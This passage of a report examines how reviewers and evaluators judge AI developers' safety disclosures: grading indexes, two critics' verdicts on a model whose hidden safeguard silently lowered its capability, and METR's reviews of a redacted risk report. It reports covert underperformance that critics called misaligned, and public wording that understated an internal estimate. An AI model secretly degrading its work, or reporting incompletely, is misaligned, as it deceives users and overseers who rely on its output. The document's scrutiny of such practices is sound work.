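The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, comes closer to grading safety. For the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gave companies letter grades based on evidence for 33 indicators in six domains. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The domain on current harms included results from safety benchmarks, so a model's behaviour could affect the grade. Most of the other domains concerned policies, governance and openness.

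All three scorecards reward disclosure more than safety. That is still useful, because outsiders can't check a company that publishes nothing. But someone choosing a model for a clinic would learn more from one relevant refusal test than from any company-wide grade.

### Two verdicts on the Fable cards

Careful readers of the same document can also disagree even when they accept the same facts. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, published *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* on Interconnects on launch day. Mowshowitz reviewed the Fable 5 card a few days later. Both considered Fable 5 the best publicly available model, accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, and condemned the hidden limit on AI development.

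Lambert thought the hidden limit discredited the wider safety case. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for other dangerous subjects. The inconsistency suggested to him that the company was protecting its market position. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible two days later, he credited the company for acting quickly but wrote that the change did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had broken.

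Mowshowitz thought the limit was legitimate but that keeping it secret was unacceptable. He accepted Anthropic's explanation that a visible filter has to block more harmless requests, but still preferred one because many more people would worry about secret interference than would ever experience it. Once Anthropic reversed the decision, he considered the matter mostly settled.

Mowshowitz and Lambert disagree partly about what to compare Fable 5 with. Mowshowitz compared it with Opus 4.8, which customers would otherwise have used, and on that basis a model that sometimes falls back to Opus 4.8 is a clear gain. Lambert wanted a tool he could rely on for building models, and by that standard Fable 5 failed. Someone who never works on AI development could reasonably side with Mowshowitz, while a small AI laboratory has more reason to share Lambert's distrust.

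A reviewer's overall verdict can also hide a result that matters to a particular reader. Mowshowitz found Fable 5.1's everyday safety mostly normal but listed several declines. In long conversations about biological weapons, the rate of appropriate responses fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 on the API, but only from 92% to 89% on claude.ai. Anthropic ran these tests without its biology classifiers, which should stop many such conversations in the product. But because the card doesn't report those classifiers' recall, a reader can't tell how much of the decline they offset.

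He also disputed one of the card's conclusions, arguing that Mythos 5.1 probably belongs in the higher of Anthropic's two cyber tiers. He added that the difference in tier mattered little in practice, since Anthropic was already applying strong safeguards.

### When an evaluator can read the private version

Commentators have to assume that the developer has not left out the worst news. Mowshowitz stated this assumption when he called Anthropic's August 2026 risk report a moderately positive sign if the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR later checked part of that report against a private version.

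The terms on which outside evaluators work with a developer affect how much their findings prove, and this includes the red teams a developer hires for a card. METR worked under three different sets of terms in one autumn. It wrote a summary for the Mythos 5.1 card under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). In October, it published a short *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). In November, it published its own *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) and a much longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

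| METR's work | Evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Card summary, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of API access | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
| Research review and assessment, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact private information; METR could disclose that it had |

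This work covered how capable and well-behaved the models were, and how much they were speeding up Anthropic's own research. None of it assessed the misuse safeguards, but the November review is unusually good evidence of how a developer turns private estimates into public conclusions.

In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

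METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, but it misled readers because "not yet" two could describe 1.2 as well as 1.97, and only 1.97 is a reason to prepare for the threshold. If the estimate had been equally likely to be too high or too low, 1.97 would have meant almost an even chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but not enough to justify leaving out the uncertainty.

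In the longer assessment, which covered a later period, most of the METR team judged that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one would not have surprised them. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

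Anthropic did not dispute the assessment. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

Conclusions about safeguards can mislead in the same way. Readers can't tell from "no critical jailbreak" or "does not meet CB-2" how close the result was to the threshold. When a developer reports only that a result is below a threshold, readers can look for the estimate, its range and its distance from the threshold. If the card gives none of these, it is safer to assume the result could be close. An outside review of one chapter also doesn't show that the others are reliable, because a company may be more candid about some risks than others.

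### Legislators as readers

Officials can ask a developer for information it left out, but they do not always get it. After METR published its assessment, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

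White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions about the acceleration but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The parliamentary committee, like any other outside reader, had to decide how far to trust METR's judgement on the redacted evidence. The letter covers METR's longer assessment but not METR's criticism of the wording in the August risk report.
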